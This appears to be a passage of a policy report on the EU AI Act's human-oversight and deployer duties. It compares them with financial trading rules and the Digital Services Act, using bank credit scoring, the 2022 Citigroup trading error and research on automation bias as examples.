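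| Staff competence | Competence, training and authority | Skills and authority in RTS 6, qualified complaint staff in the DSA | Possibly the 2018 data protection guidelines | Resemblance |
| Logging | Automatic logs of the system's operation | Order records under MiFID II and RTS 6 | Expert group's principle of traceability | Resemblance |
| Human review | Ability to reverse an output, double check of biometric matches | Complaint decisions under the DSA that are not solely automated | GDPR Article 22 | Probably a common source |
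| Risk assessment | Risk management throughout a system's life | Annual self-assessment in RTS 6, systemic risk assessment in the DSA | Medical device law | Resemblance |

Human review gets a higher grade because the GDPR plausibly influenced both laws. The DSA forbids platforms to decide complaints "solely" by automated means, which resembles the GDPR's phrase "based solely on automated processing". For the AI Act, the expert group cited Article 22 of the GDPR directly. The grade is only "probably" because the DSA's resemblance to the GDPR rests on a few common words.

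The similarity between the logging rules is mostly superficial. High-frequency trading firms must keep records of their orders for five years so that supervisors can reconstruct what happened in the market. The AI Act requires a system to record events automatically so that its own behaviour can be traced, and the logs must normally be kept for at least six months. The European Commission explained why it wanted traceability with the example of a recruitment decision. Without records, an authority could not work out how the employer had reached the decision or whether it was discriminatory.

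Article 14 also lacks three requirements found in RTS 6, which is further evidence against RTS 6 as its model. They are a second monitor who is independent of the trader, a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and automatic blocks on orders that exceed the firm's limits. A drafter would be most likely to notice these requirements, because they are specific and supervisors had already enforced them. The drafters may have studied RTS 6 and considered it too detailed for a law that covers so many products, but if so, its influence on the article was too slight to show.

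### Where the DSA did leave a mark

The DSA's influence is most plausible outside Article 14, in the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules, and negotiators settled them only in December 2023, when the DSA was already law.

The DSA and the AI Act's rules on models both have a top category with the strictest duties. The DSA defines this category by a platform's number of users. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to belong in the top category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. In both cases the company must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission enforces this duty.

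The wording is also close. The DSA requires platforms to assess "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security and public health, among other things. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on the same three interests, as well as on safety and society as a whole. The term "systemic risk" alone would be weak evidence, since financial regulators used it long before either law. Together, the longer phrase, the matching interests and the similar structure make carried-over wording the most likely grade.

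A recital of the AI Act also refers to the DSA by name. If a very large platform has built a general-purpose model into its service, the DSA's risk-management framework applies to the model, and the platform is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This shows that the negotiators had the DSA's risk assessments in mind, though the recital coordinates the two laws and does not describe one as based on the other.

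Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks, but they have no duty equivalent to Article 14's requirement for human oversight.

In 2023, Parliament tried to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms as high-risk, which would have applied Article 14 to the software that selects which posts users see. The amendment cited the DSA's definition of "very large" to determine which companies it covered.

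But the oversight requirement itself would not have come from the DSA. In a recital accompanying the amendment, Parliament said that platforms should meet the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, and that this should help them comply with their risk duties under the DSA. Parliament thus wanted to use the AI Act to strengthen the platform rules, and Article 14 had already been proposed two years earlier.

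## The duties of deployers and the link to financial services law

Article 26 requires deployers to provide suitable people for oversight, which a software company cannot do for them. It also contains the most direct link between the AI Act's oversight rules and financial services law, because a bank can fulfil one of its duties under the article by complying with the financial rules that already apply to it.

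### What a deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they follow a system's instructions for use. If the instructions for a bank's credit-scoring software require loan officers to examine borderline applications, the bank must arrange this. Much of the bank's duty therefore depends on what the software company wrote, and the duty is unclear if the instructions are vague.

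Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these words. For a loan officer, competence would include knowing what a score of 40 means, and authority would include being able to approve an applicant whom the system recommends refusing. Support most naturally means a colleague who can answer technical questions, a manager who doesn't treat every override as a mistake, and enough time for each file, which a bank would have trouble showing if it gave its officers 200 files a day.

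The bank could respond that it may set workloads as it sees fit, because paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. But if that freedom had no limits, the requirement to provide support would be almost meaningless.

To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The 2021 proposal required only relevance.

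The bank must also monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and notify both the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the authorities and any importer or distributor. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so the bank might have to report a system that refused people because of their ethnic origin.

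The bank has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. If the software company runs the system on its own servers, it may hold the logs instead.

Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the people affected. Before using a high-risk system at work, such as software that evaluates loan officers' performance, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The bank must also tell loan applicants that it uses the scoring system, because the system helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a refused applicant can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. Neither article entitles the applicant to a new decision, but the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive lets consumers ask for a human review of an automated credit assessment.

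Public bodies have further duties. For example, police who use facial recognition on recorded footage in a targeted search for a suspect must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects "solely" on the system's output. The DSA has a similar rule for complaints about moderation, but the police rule applies to the first decision.

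### Who added the staffing duty

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require users to choose suitable overseers. Article 29 required them to follow the instructions, enter relevant data, monitor the system and keep logs. The article mentioned human oversight only to protect the user's discretion over its own resources. A bank could have assigned oversight to an untrained temporary worker, unless the instructions ruled that out.

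In its general approach of December 2022, the Council of the European Union added a duty for users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the Council's cover note, the approach was meant to clarify how responsibilities are divided between the companies that develop, supply and use AI.

Parliament's amendments of June 2023 contained a duty similar to the one the Council had introduced. Deployers that had control over a system would have had to ensure that its overseers were competent, properly qualified and trained, and had the necessary resources. The final Act uses the Council's sentence and adds "the necessary support", which probably came from Parliament, since it had proposed the phrase for Article 14.

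The institutions settled Article 29 fairly late. In a note of 24 November 2023, the Council of the European Union listed the articles that negotiators had provisionally agreed at the second and third trilogues, and Article 29 was not among them. Neither this note nor the earlier cover note connects the staffing duty with trading. The duty resembles the staffing rules in RTS 6, but these notes do not show that it came from them.

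### Compared with a trading firm

RTS 6 is much more specific about the people involved:

| | Trading firm under RTS 6 | Deployer under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand the system | Enough staff with skills that the firm has specified, plus a general understanding among compliance staff | The people assigned to oversight, to the extent "necessary" |
| Who may stop it | Staff with access to the kill functionality, under a policy on when to use it | Overseers, through the stop function required by Article 14, and the organisation, which must suspend use if it sees a risk |
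| Who else must monitor it | A risk control function independent of the trader | Nobody in particular |
| Who answers for failure | The firm, even if it bought the software | The provider for the design and the deployer for the use |

The bank could comply with Article 26 by assigning oversight to one loan officer who reports to the head of lending. If lending targets made that officer reluctant to question the system, nobody else would be required to notice. On a trading desk, the independent risk function exists partly to catch this kind of problem. A large bank may well have a second monitor, but Article 26 does not require one.

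The last row of the table matters most after something has gone wrong. The supervisor of a trading firm knows whom to hold responsible. But when a bank wrongly refuses hundreds of people because of a scoring system, an authority first has to establish whether the software company designed poor controls or the bank used good ones badly. Each company can blame the other, and both may be partly at fault. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, and for a large company the higher limit applies.

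The two companies may also answer to different authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final form of the Digital Omnibus, gives the AI Office exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise a provider whose system is built on its own general-purpose model. A deployer stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If an AI company built the scoring system on its own model and sold it to an unrelated bank, the AI Office would examine the system's design and a national authority would examine how the bank used it.

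### How financial firms can meet the monitoring duty

EU financial services law requires certain financial institutions to follow rules on internal governance, meaning how a firm is managed and how it controls its risks. If such an institution complies with those rules, Article 26(5) of the AI Act treats it as having fulfilled the duty to monitor a high-risk system.

The AI Act lets financial institutions keep technical documentation and automatic logs with the records that financial law requires, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU AI Act and Respective Regulation of Financial Services* explains. If a bank builds its own scoring system and so becomes a provider, its governance rules also replace the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

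These provisions do not remove the duty to assign suitable overseers, because the special rule in Article 26(5) covers only "the monitoring obligation" and that duty is in a separate paragraph. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* also treats human oversight as an obligation that applies to financial institutions alongside their existing rules.

The scope of the special rule is less clear within paragraph 5. The subparagraph that contains the monitoring obligation also requires deployers to suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents. The special rule is better read as covering only monitoring, although a bank might argue that its governance rules cover all three duties. Suspending a system and informing an authority are different acts from monitoring, and recital 158 calls the exceptions for financial institutions "limited derogations". Under this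 reading, a bank can rely on its usual procedures to detect a problem but must follow the AI Act once it has found one.

Even the narrow reading carries a risk because, as Hogan Lovells point out, prudential rules for financial institutions focus on financial stability, while the AI Act centres on fundamental rights. Banking law requires a bank to monitor the risks it faces itself, but a scoring system can be good for the bank's finances and still treat applicants unfairly.

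Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans. The system accepts 8,000 of them, and 240 of those borrowers fail to repay, a default rate of 3%. It refuses the other 2,000, including 500 self-employed applicants who would have repaid. The bank loses some interest income, but its default rate is still 3%, because people who never received a loan cannot default. If the bank monitors only its losses, it may conclude that the system is working well.

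Banking supervisors pay some attention to this problem. Under the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on lending, banks should detect and prevent bias in automated credit decisions. How well the special rule protects applicants will depend on whether supervisors check for unfair refusals as carefully as they check for bad loans.

### Which financial laws the Act names

In the 2021 proposal, the special rule covered only credit institutions, which are essentially banks. It referred to Article 74 of Directive 2013/36/EU, a banking law that requires clear lines of responsibility and effective risk management. The Council widened the rule to financial institutions in general. It also added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses, which helps explain why the rule had to cover more than banks.

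Recital 158 of the final Act explains the link to financial law. The version reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 158* names six laws:

- the regulation and the directive on capital requirements and supervision for banks and investment firms
- the 2008 directive on consumer credit
- the directive on mortgage credit
- the Solvency II directive on insurance companies
- the directive on selling insurance

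MiFID II is not among them, and the proposal's provisions on financial institutions did not name it either. The two laws on capital and supervision mention investment firms in their titles, but neither law contains the controls on trading algorithms found in MiFID II and RTS 6.

The recital lists most of these laws to identify the authorities that should enforce the AI Act. Under the recital, financial supervisors should enforce the Act for AI systems that financial institutions provide or use, unless a member state chooses another authority. A banking supervisor could then check a credit-scoring system during its ordinary inspections. National supervisors that take part in the EU's joint banking supervision should also pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

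MiFID II may still matter indirectly. The recital extends the special treatment to "other types of financial institutions" with internal governance requirements, and MiFID II imposes such requirements on investment firms. An investment firm that uses a high-risk system could therefore argue that it satisfies the monitoring duty by following the directive's general rules on how to run an investment firm. It could not rely on the rules on the five-second alert and the kill functionality, which apply only to trading algorithms.

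The special rule shows that the drafters relied on financial law to avoid duplication, not that they copied its model of control. The article excuses financial institutions from a duty that the drafters thought other law already covered. According to Recital 158, the exceptions are meant to avoid overlaps.

*The EU AI Act* (Almada, 2024), which discusses the Act's implications for finance, also traces the Act's requirements to product safety law. The reference to financial law is therefore documented, but it is evidence of coordination and does not support the idea that the trading rules were a model for Article 26.

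### What neither the bank nor its supplier clearly has to do

The provider must ensure that the system meets the Act's technical requirements, as Article 16 states in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The bank takes responsibility for how it uses the system. In the credit-scoring example, the division works well for some tasks and leaves gaps in others:

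| Task | Software company | Bank | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a score | Provides a way to enter a different decision | Gives officers the authority to use it | Little |
| Handling self-employed applicants | Discloses that the system is less reliable for them | Trains officers to recognise these cases | Whether disclosure and training are enough if the scores remain poor |
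| Checking debts reported by a credit bureau | Designs the system to cope with errors | Checks the data it controls | Who checks data that go straight from the bureau to the system |
| Finding unfair refusals | Examines its training data for bias | Monitors the system as the instructions describe | Who looks for bias that arises only among this bank's customers |
| Setting workloads | May recommend a time for each file | Supplies the officers | How many files are too many |

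Credit bureau data are a problem because the bank's duty covers only input data it controls. If the software retrieves an applicant's debt record directly from the bureau, the bank may not see the record before the score appears. The software company did not create the record either. Privacy law gives the applicant some protection by requiring personal data to be accurate, but Article 26 does not clearly require anyone to compare the record with the applicant's own documents.

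Bias may also appear only after the sale. Suppose the software company tested its system on borrowers from several countries and found no serious problem, but the bank lends mainly in a region with many seasonal workers. The system may treat their irregular income as a warning sign and refuse a disproportionate number of people from one ethnic group. The software company must monitor its product after release, but it depends partly on information from the bank. The bank must monitor the system according to the company's instructions, which might not mention seasonal work.

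The Digital Omnibus made this kind of bias easier to investigate. Privacy law normally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, so a bank may lack the information it needs to compare refusal rates between groups. The new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The article expressly does not require deployers to look for bias.

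### Whether deployers can make up for poor design

There is a good argument for giving deployers a large share of the responsibility. Recital 93 of the AI Act describes them as best placed to understand how a system will be used in practice, and therefore able to identify risks the provider did not foresee. A company that sells scoring software to 50 banks cannot know how each bank trains its officers or which customers it serves. If the provider alone were responsible, a bank could buy a well-designed system, ignore its warnings and blame the provider for the result.

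This knowledge is of limited use if the system lacks workable controls. Suppose the scoring software sends a refusal letter as soon as a score falls below 50, and officers can change the decision only by asking the software company to reopen the file. Even if the bank hired experienced officers, trained them well and gave them full authority, they could not stop a wrongful refusal in time. Article 26 would make the bank responsible for these officers even though the software prevents them from using their skills.

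Article 14 should keep such a product off the market, since it requires the provider to make it possible to override and reverse outputs. If a defective system reaches the bank anyway, the bank can complain to the provider or stop using the system. It may also be able to solve the problem in its own software, for example by holding every refusal letter until an officer releases it. None of these options lets the bank inspect or repair the scoring system itself.

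Under Article 25, a bank that deploys a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. The bank must then show that the whole system complies with the Act, including parts it did not design. A small lender that only wants a better override button therefore has good reason not to modify the system.

The Digital Omnibus gives some help to a deployer that takes this step. The original provider must give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It can avoid these duties if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An ordinary deployer receives instructions that describe the system's limitations, but Article 26 gives it no comparable right of access for testing. The bank would therefore gain a right to closer access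 only after accepting responsibility for the design.

Contracts can fill part of this gap. A large bank can demand test results and a working override before it signs, while a small lender may have to accept a standard product. ESMA addresses a similar problem by advising trading firms to secure a contractual right to suspend outsourced algorithms. Article 26 does not require such terms.

The objection is therefore a reason to enforce Article 14 strictly, but not to drop the staffing duty. Good controls are of little use to officers who lack time or authority, which only deployers can give them. Banks should be held responsible for poor staffing even when they blame their supplier, and authorities should not expect training to make up for a missing control.

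### AI literacy after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 sets a more general duty on the AI literacy of staff, meaning the skills and knowledge they need to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. It covers providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. It has applied since February 2025, while Article 26 does not yet apply.

The AI Act originally required companies to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have removed this obligation and had EU and national authorities encourage companies to train their staff. Parliament wanted to keep a softer duty on companies. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* summarises it as a requirement to take steps to help improve literacy. Parliament adopted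 its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

The final version requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf. Companies must consider these people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the system will be used. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level of literacy, but a company that does nothing breaks the rule.

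According to the recitals to the European Union's amending regulation, a strict obligation did not suit every type of company and created an extra burden, particularly for smaller ones. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together member state representatives, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

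Article 4 is not limited to high-risk systems, so it also covers trading firms and platforms when their software meets the Act's definition of AI. These employers must support the AI literacy of staff such as traders who monitor an AI-based algorithm and moderators who work with an AI filter. This duty adds little to the skill requirements for traders in RTS 6. It may matter more for moderators, because the DSA requires qualified staff for complaints but sets no general training standard for people who make the first decision about a post.

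Despite the weaker wording of Article 4, people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the "necessary" competence and training, because the Digital Omnibus left Article 26 unchanged. Under Recital 91 of the AI Act, this competence should include an adequate level of AI literacy. From December 2027, a bank could satisfy Article 4 with a sensible online course and still breach Article 26 if the officers who oversee its scoring system complete the course but cannot interpret a score.

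## Automation bias and what the AI Act does about it

An officer who knows what a score means may still trust it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe automation bias as a human tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions excessively and without justification. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act names the bias, but the only remedy it prescribes is awareness, which works only if knowing about the bias improves people's decisions.

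### Two kinds of error and three lookalikes

Automation bias produces errors of commission and errors of omission, a distinction that Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, takes from earlier psychological research. A loan officer makes an error of commission by refusing an applicant because of a score of 42 when the payslips in the file show the score is wrong. The same officer makes an error of omission by approving a forged application because the fraud filter did not flag it.

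A bad decision that follows a bad recommendation does not prove automation bias. A useful test is whether the officer would have decided better without the recommendation, given the same file, the same time and the same powers. If not, the cause lies elsewhere. Three other problems can look the same from outside:

| Problem | What happens at the bank | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The officer could disagree with the score but gives it more weight than the file justifies | Asking officers for their own view before they see the score |
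| Alert fatigue | The software flags so many files for trivial reasons that the officer stops reading the flags | Fewer alerts, with the serious ones first |
| Lack of time | The officer has 200 files a day and cannot open the payslips | Fewer files |
| Lack of authority | The officer sees the mistake, but a manager blocks the override | Power to override |

Alert fatigue is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the person ignores the software when it is right. The other two problems can contribute to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload and task complexity among its causes, so an overworked officer may rely on the score because it is quick. But a reminder about automation bias does not help an officer who already distrusts the score and is not allowed to overrule it.

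### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen accepted either the value of the basket or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth almost $7,700. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

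Before continuing, the trader checked a field that normally shows the value of the whole basket. A data feed had failed that morning, so the software had used a price of -1 instead of the real one, and the field showed minus 58 million. Apart from the sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, should have given the value of the whole basket, but it showed only that the system lacked the market data to calculate it.

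The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling down. The hard blocks still stopped orders worth $248 billion. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final pop-up that showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

Further automatic controls stopped or suspended most of what was left. By the time the trader cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after placing it, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Several European share indices dropped for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million. Germany's supervisor fined a sister company just under €13 million, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). That company had outsourced monitoring its algorithmic trading to London but was still responsible for it, as Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) explains.

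Automation bias best explains why the trader accepted the false value. The software displayed a wrong figure, and the trader relied on it even though the correct one was on the same screen. But the figure also confirmed what the trader already believed, so even this was not purely automation bias.

Automation bias does not explain the overridden warnings, because someone who trusted the software too much would have taken them seriously. Alert fatigue is a more likely explanation, and the PRA's notice contains some evidence for it. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that nobody in the region checked whether overrides of certain soft limits were appropriate. Traders therefore saw the warning often and had little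 reason to expect questions about dismissing it. The regulators blamed the design of the pop-up, so fatigue remains an inference.

The trader had the authority to cancel everything, because the pop-up also offered a button for doing so. The trader probably had enough time too. Reading all 711 lines would have meant going through 40 screens, which takes a little over three minutes at five seconds per screen, and the algorithm was going to spread the sales over the rest of the day.

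Lack of staff and time does help explain why nobody else stopped the order. The desk that monitored such orders had had a vacancy for a year, and another desk was covering for it that day because of scheduled leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup.

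A second monitoring team saw very little of the problem because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. This resembles an error of omission, but if the team had no other way to notice the problem, the filter was at fault and the team can't be blamed for trusting it. The team sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the mistake by looking at a separate risk system, not through the 711 warnings from the first system. The risk system showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing fast, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion.

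Within two weeks, Citigroup had introduced a hard block that cancels any basket worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had used such a block since 2013. The block would have stopped the order whether the trader was biased, tired or careless, and the automatic limits in the trading rules have the same advantage.

### What was known by April 2021

Researchers were studying automation bias long before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and much of the early work came from aviation. Green cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey as evidence that both experts and novices are susceptible to it. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the remaining part harder and erode the skills needed for it.

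Evidence also came from newer systems. Green describes a 2020 study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

Other studies, by contrast, found that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. By 2021 the drafters could therefore have known that people both follow and overrule algorithms when they should not.

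Neither MiFID II nor the EU's moderation laws mention automation bias, so the wording of Article 14(4)(b) cannot have come from them. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. RTS 6 deals with some of the effects of automation bias, because hard limits and an independent second monitor still work when a trader trusts an algorithm too much. The DSA's rule on complaints has no specific safeguard against staff who routinely accept the software's suggestion.

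The clause was already in the Commission's draft, but Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why it was included. They quote a fuller explanation from Parliament, which referred to experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. Parliament's remedy went beyond awareness and called for safety by design and oversight based on appropriate training. The recitals of the final Act do not repeat Parliament's explanation.

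### An experiment with hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, has since run an experiment that closely resembles the bank example. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to test whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The team had described the design in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

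The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they could measure, so they asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. The participants also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much of it to pay back. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models used neither characteristic and were about 85% accurate, compared with about 91% for the generic models.

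Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. 460 of them decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Participants followed the AI only weakly. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation, whichever kind of model they had, but participants with AI earned no more than those without it.

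The recommendations still changed who was chosen. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair models, and with the generic models it turned into discrimination against women. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, to about the same degree with or without AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Their figures support that conclusion, but also show that low trust alone is not a safeguard, because a biased system can disadvantage a group by swaying just a few decisions in every hundred, always in the same direction.

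The experiment also provides some evidence on whether awareness protects against automation bias. The researchers told participants who used a generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The model influenced their choices anyway. This evidence is not conclusive, because no group used a generic model without the warning, which may have reduced the model's influence. The warning also concerned the system's bias, whereas Article 14(4)(b) concerns the overseer's own tendency to rely on the system.

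The stakes were low, with average earnings of about €6 for the human resources staff and €4.40 for the bankers. Professionals might take more care over a real mortgage, but they might also defer more to software their employer had bought. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

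### From awareness to better decisions

Article 14(4)(b) concerns a tendency to rely too much on the system's "output". This wording clearly covers a loan officer who follows a wrong recommendation, but errors of omission less clearly, because a fraud filter that misses a forged application may show the officer nothing. The absence of a flag can reasonably count as an output, but a provider that reads the clause narrowly might warn officers only about bad recommendations.

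For awareness to improve decisions, five things have to be true:

1. The provider's measures make overseers aware of the bias, and the awareness lasts.
2. Overseers who know about the bias notice when it is affecting them.
3. They have the time, information and authority to check the output.
4. Checking helps them to tell wrong outputs from right ones.
5. They correct more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones.

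Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify people that automation bias exists. The word "remain" in the clause suggests that a single notice is not enough. A loan officer who reads about the bias in a training course in January may have forgotten it by June, but if a reminder appeared on every file, the officer would soon click it away without reading it.

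Noticing the bias at the right moment is much harder, and is probably the weakest step. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, psychologists mainly understand automation bias as a problem of misplaced attention. People whose attention is misplaced have difficulty noticing that it is. An officer may feel equally confident accepting a correct score or a wrong one, and cannot work out which files to reopen just from knowing that people over-rely on software.

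Overseers' time and authority depend mostly on the bank, which must support them under Article 26. The provider has more influence over the information they see. An officer who becomes suspicious of a score can check it only if the screen also shows something to compare it with, such as the payslips and the debt record.

The evidence on whether checking works is mixed but mostly discouraging. Green cites studies in which people rejected accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones, and concludes that people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm. By contrast, in a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that helps them decide which reports of neglect to investigate. People probably do better when they know something the system does not, as the Citigroup trader did after opening the risk system.

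Some measures, such as giving officers fewer files or hiding the score at first, may reduce automation bias without making anyone aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that the Act limits the remedies unnecessarily by requiring only awareness. They also argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so measures that fail to reduce the bias should not count as compliance. This reading is sensible, but a provider could reply that the legislators wrote "aware" when they could have written "prevent".

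### When a reviewer adds errors

Even a reviewer who catches many mistakes can make the overall result worse. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 20 of the wrong ones (40%), leaving 30. But the reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The expected total is 58.5 errors, compared with 50 without review.

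The break-even point is where the new errors equal the corrected ones. The reviewer corrects 20 errors, so the review does no good if the reviewer spoils 20 or more of the 950 correct decisions:

20 ÷ 950 ≈ 2.1%

The reviewer in the example is above this rate. Equivalently, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right, and here only 20 out of 48.5 are (about 41%).

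The same method shows what happens when the reviewer or the system changes. All the rates are invented:

| Case | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 40%, wrongly overturns 3% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Catches 40%, wrongly overturns 2% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly overturns 4% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Better system: catches 40%, wrongly overturns 2% | 10 | 4 | 19.8 | 25.8 |

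Suppose a strong warning about automation bias makes the reviewer in the second row more suspicious of everything. The reviewer might then perform as in the third row, catching 50% more errors but wrongly changing twice the share of correct decisions. The total would rise from 49 errors to 58, even though the warning had worked as intended.

Laux and Ruschemeier call this overcorrection. The Act names the tendency to trust a system too much but not the tendency to trust it too little, so they think providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage too many overrides. The deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences. They suggest that the Act's focus may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if it leads to some human mistakes.

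The last row of the table shows that a more accurate system is harder to review usefully. With only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the break-even rate falls from 2.1% to 0.4%, because reviewers have few errors to correct and many correct decisions they could wrongly change. As AI systems improve, checking every decision will become harder to justify on accuracy grounds.

These sums treat all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If each error the reviewer corrects would have done twice as much harm as each error the reviewer adds, the 20 corrections in the first row count as 40, against 28.5 new errors, and the reviewer is worth having. A bank might reasonably take this view if its system's typical mistake is to refuse a mortgage to someone who could afford it, and the reviewer's typical mistake is to approve a small loan that the borrower fails to repay.

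A bank can also improve the result by choosing which files to review. Suppose 100 borderline files contain 30 of the system's 50 errors, and the reviewer in the first row checks only those files. The reviewer corrects 12 errors and adds about two, so the total falls to about 40. The same reviewer, with the same habits, now helps because the bank has assigned them the files where the system is most often wrong. Article 14 allows selective review, but it does not require providers to find out where their system's errors are concentrated and direct overseers there.

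### Green's objection and the rest of the Act

Green objects more broadly to human oversight as a policy. He examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

He finds two flaws in these policies. They assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most of the evidence suggests people cannot. This assumption also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the presence of a person gives false reassurance. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision.

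Green does not want algorithms to decide alone. Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

His criticism applies more to some parts of Article 14 than others, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. It therefore applies most strongly to the loan officer who reviews individual scores, and less to the manager who watches the refusal rate and can stop the system.

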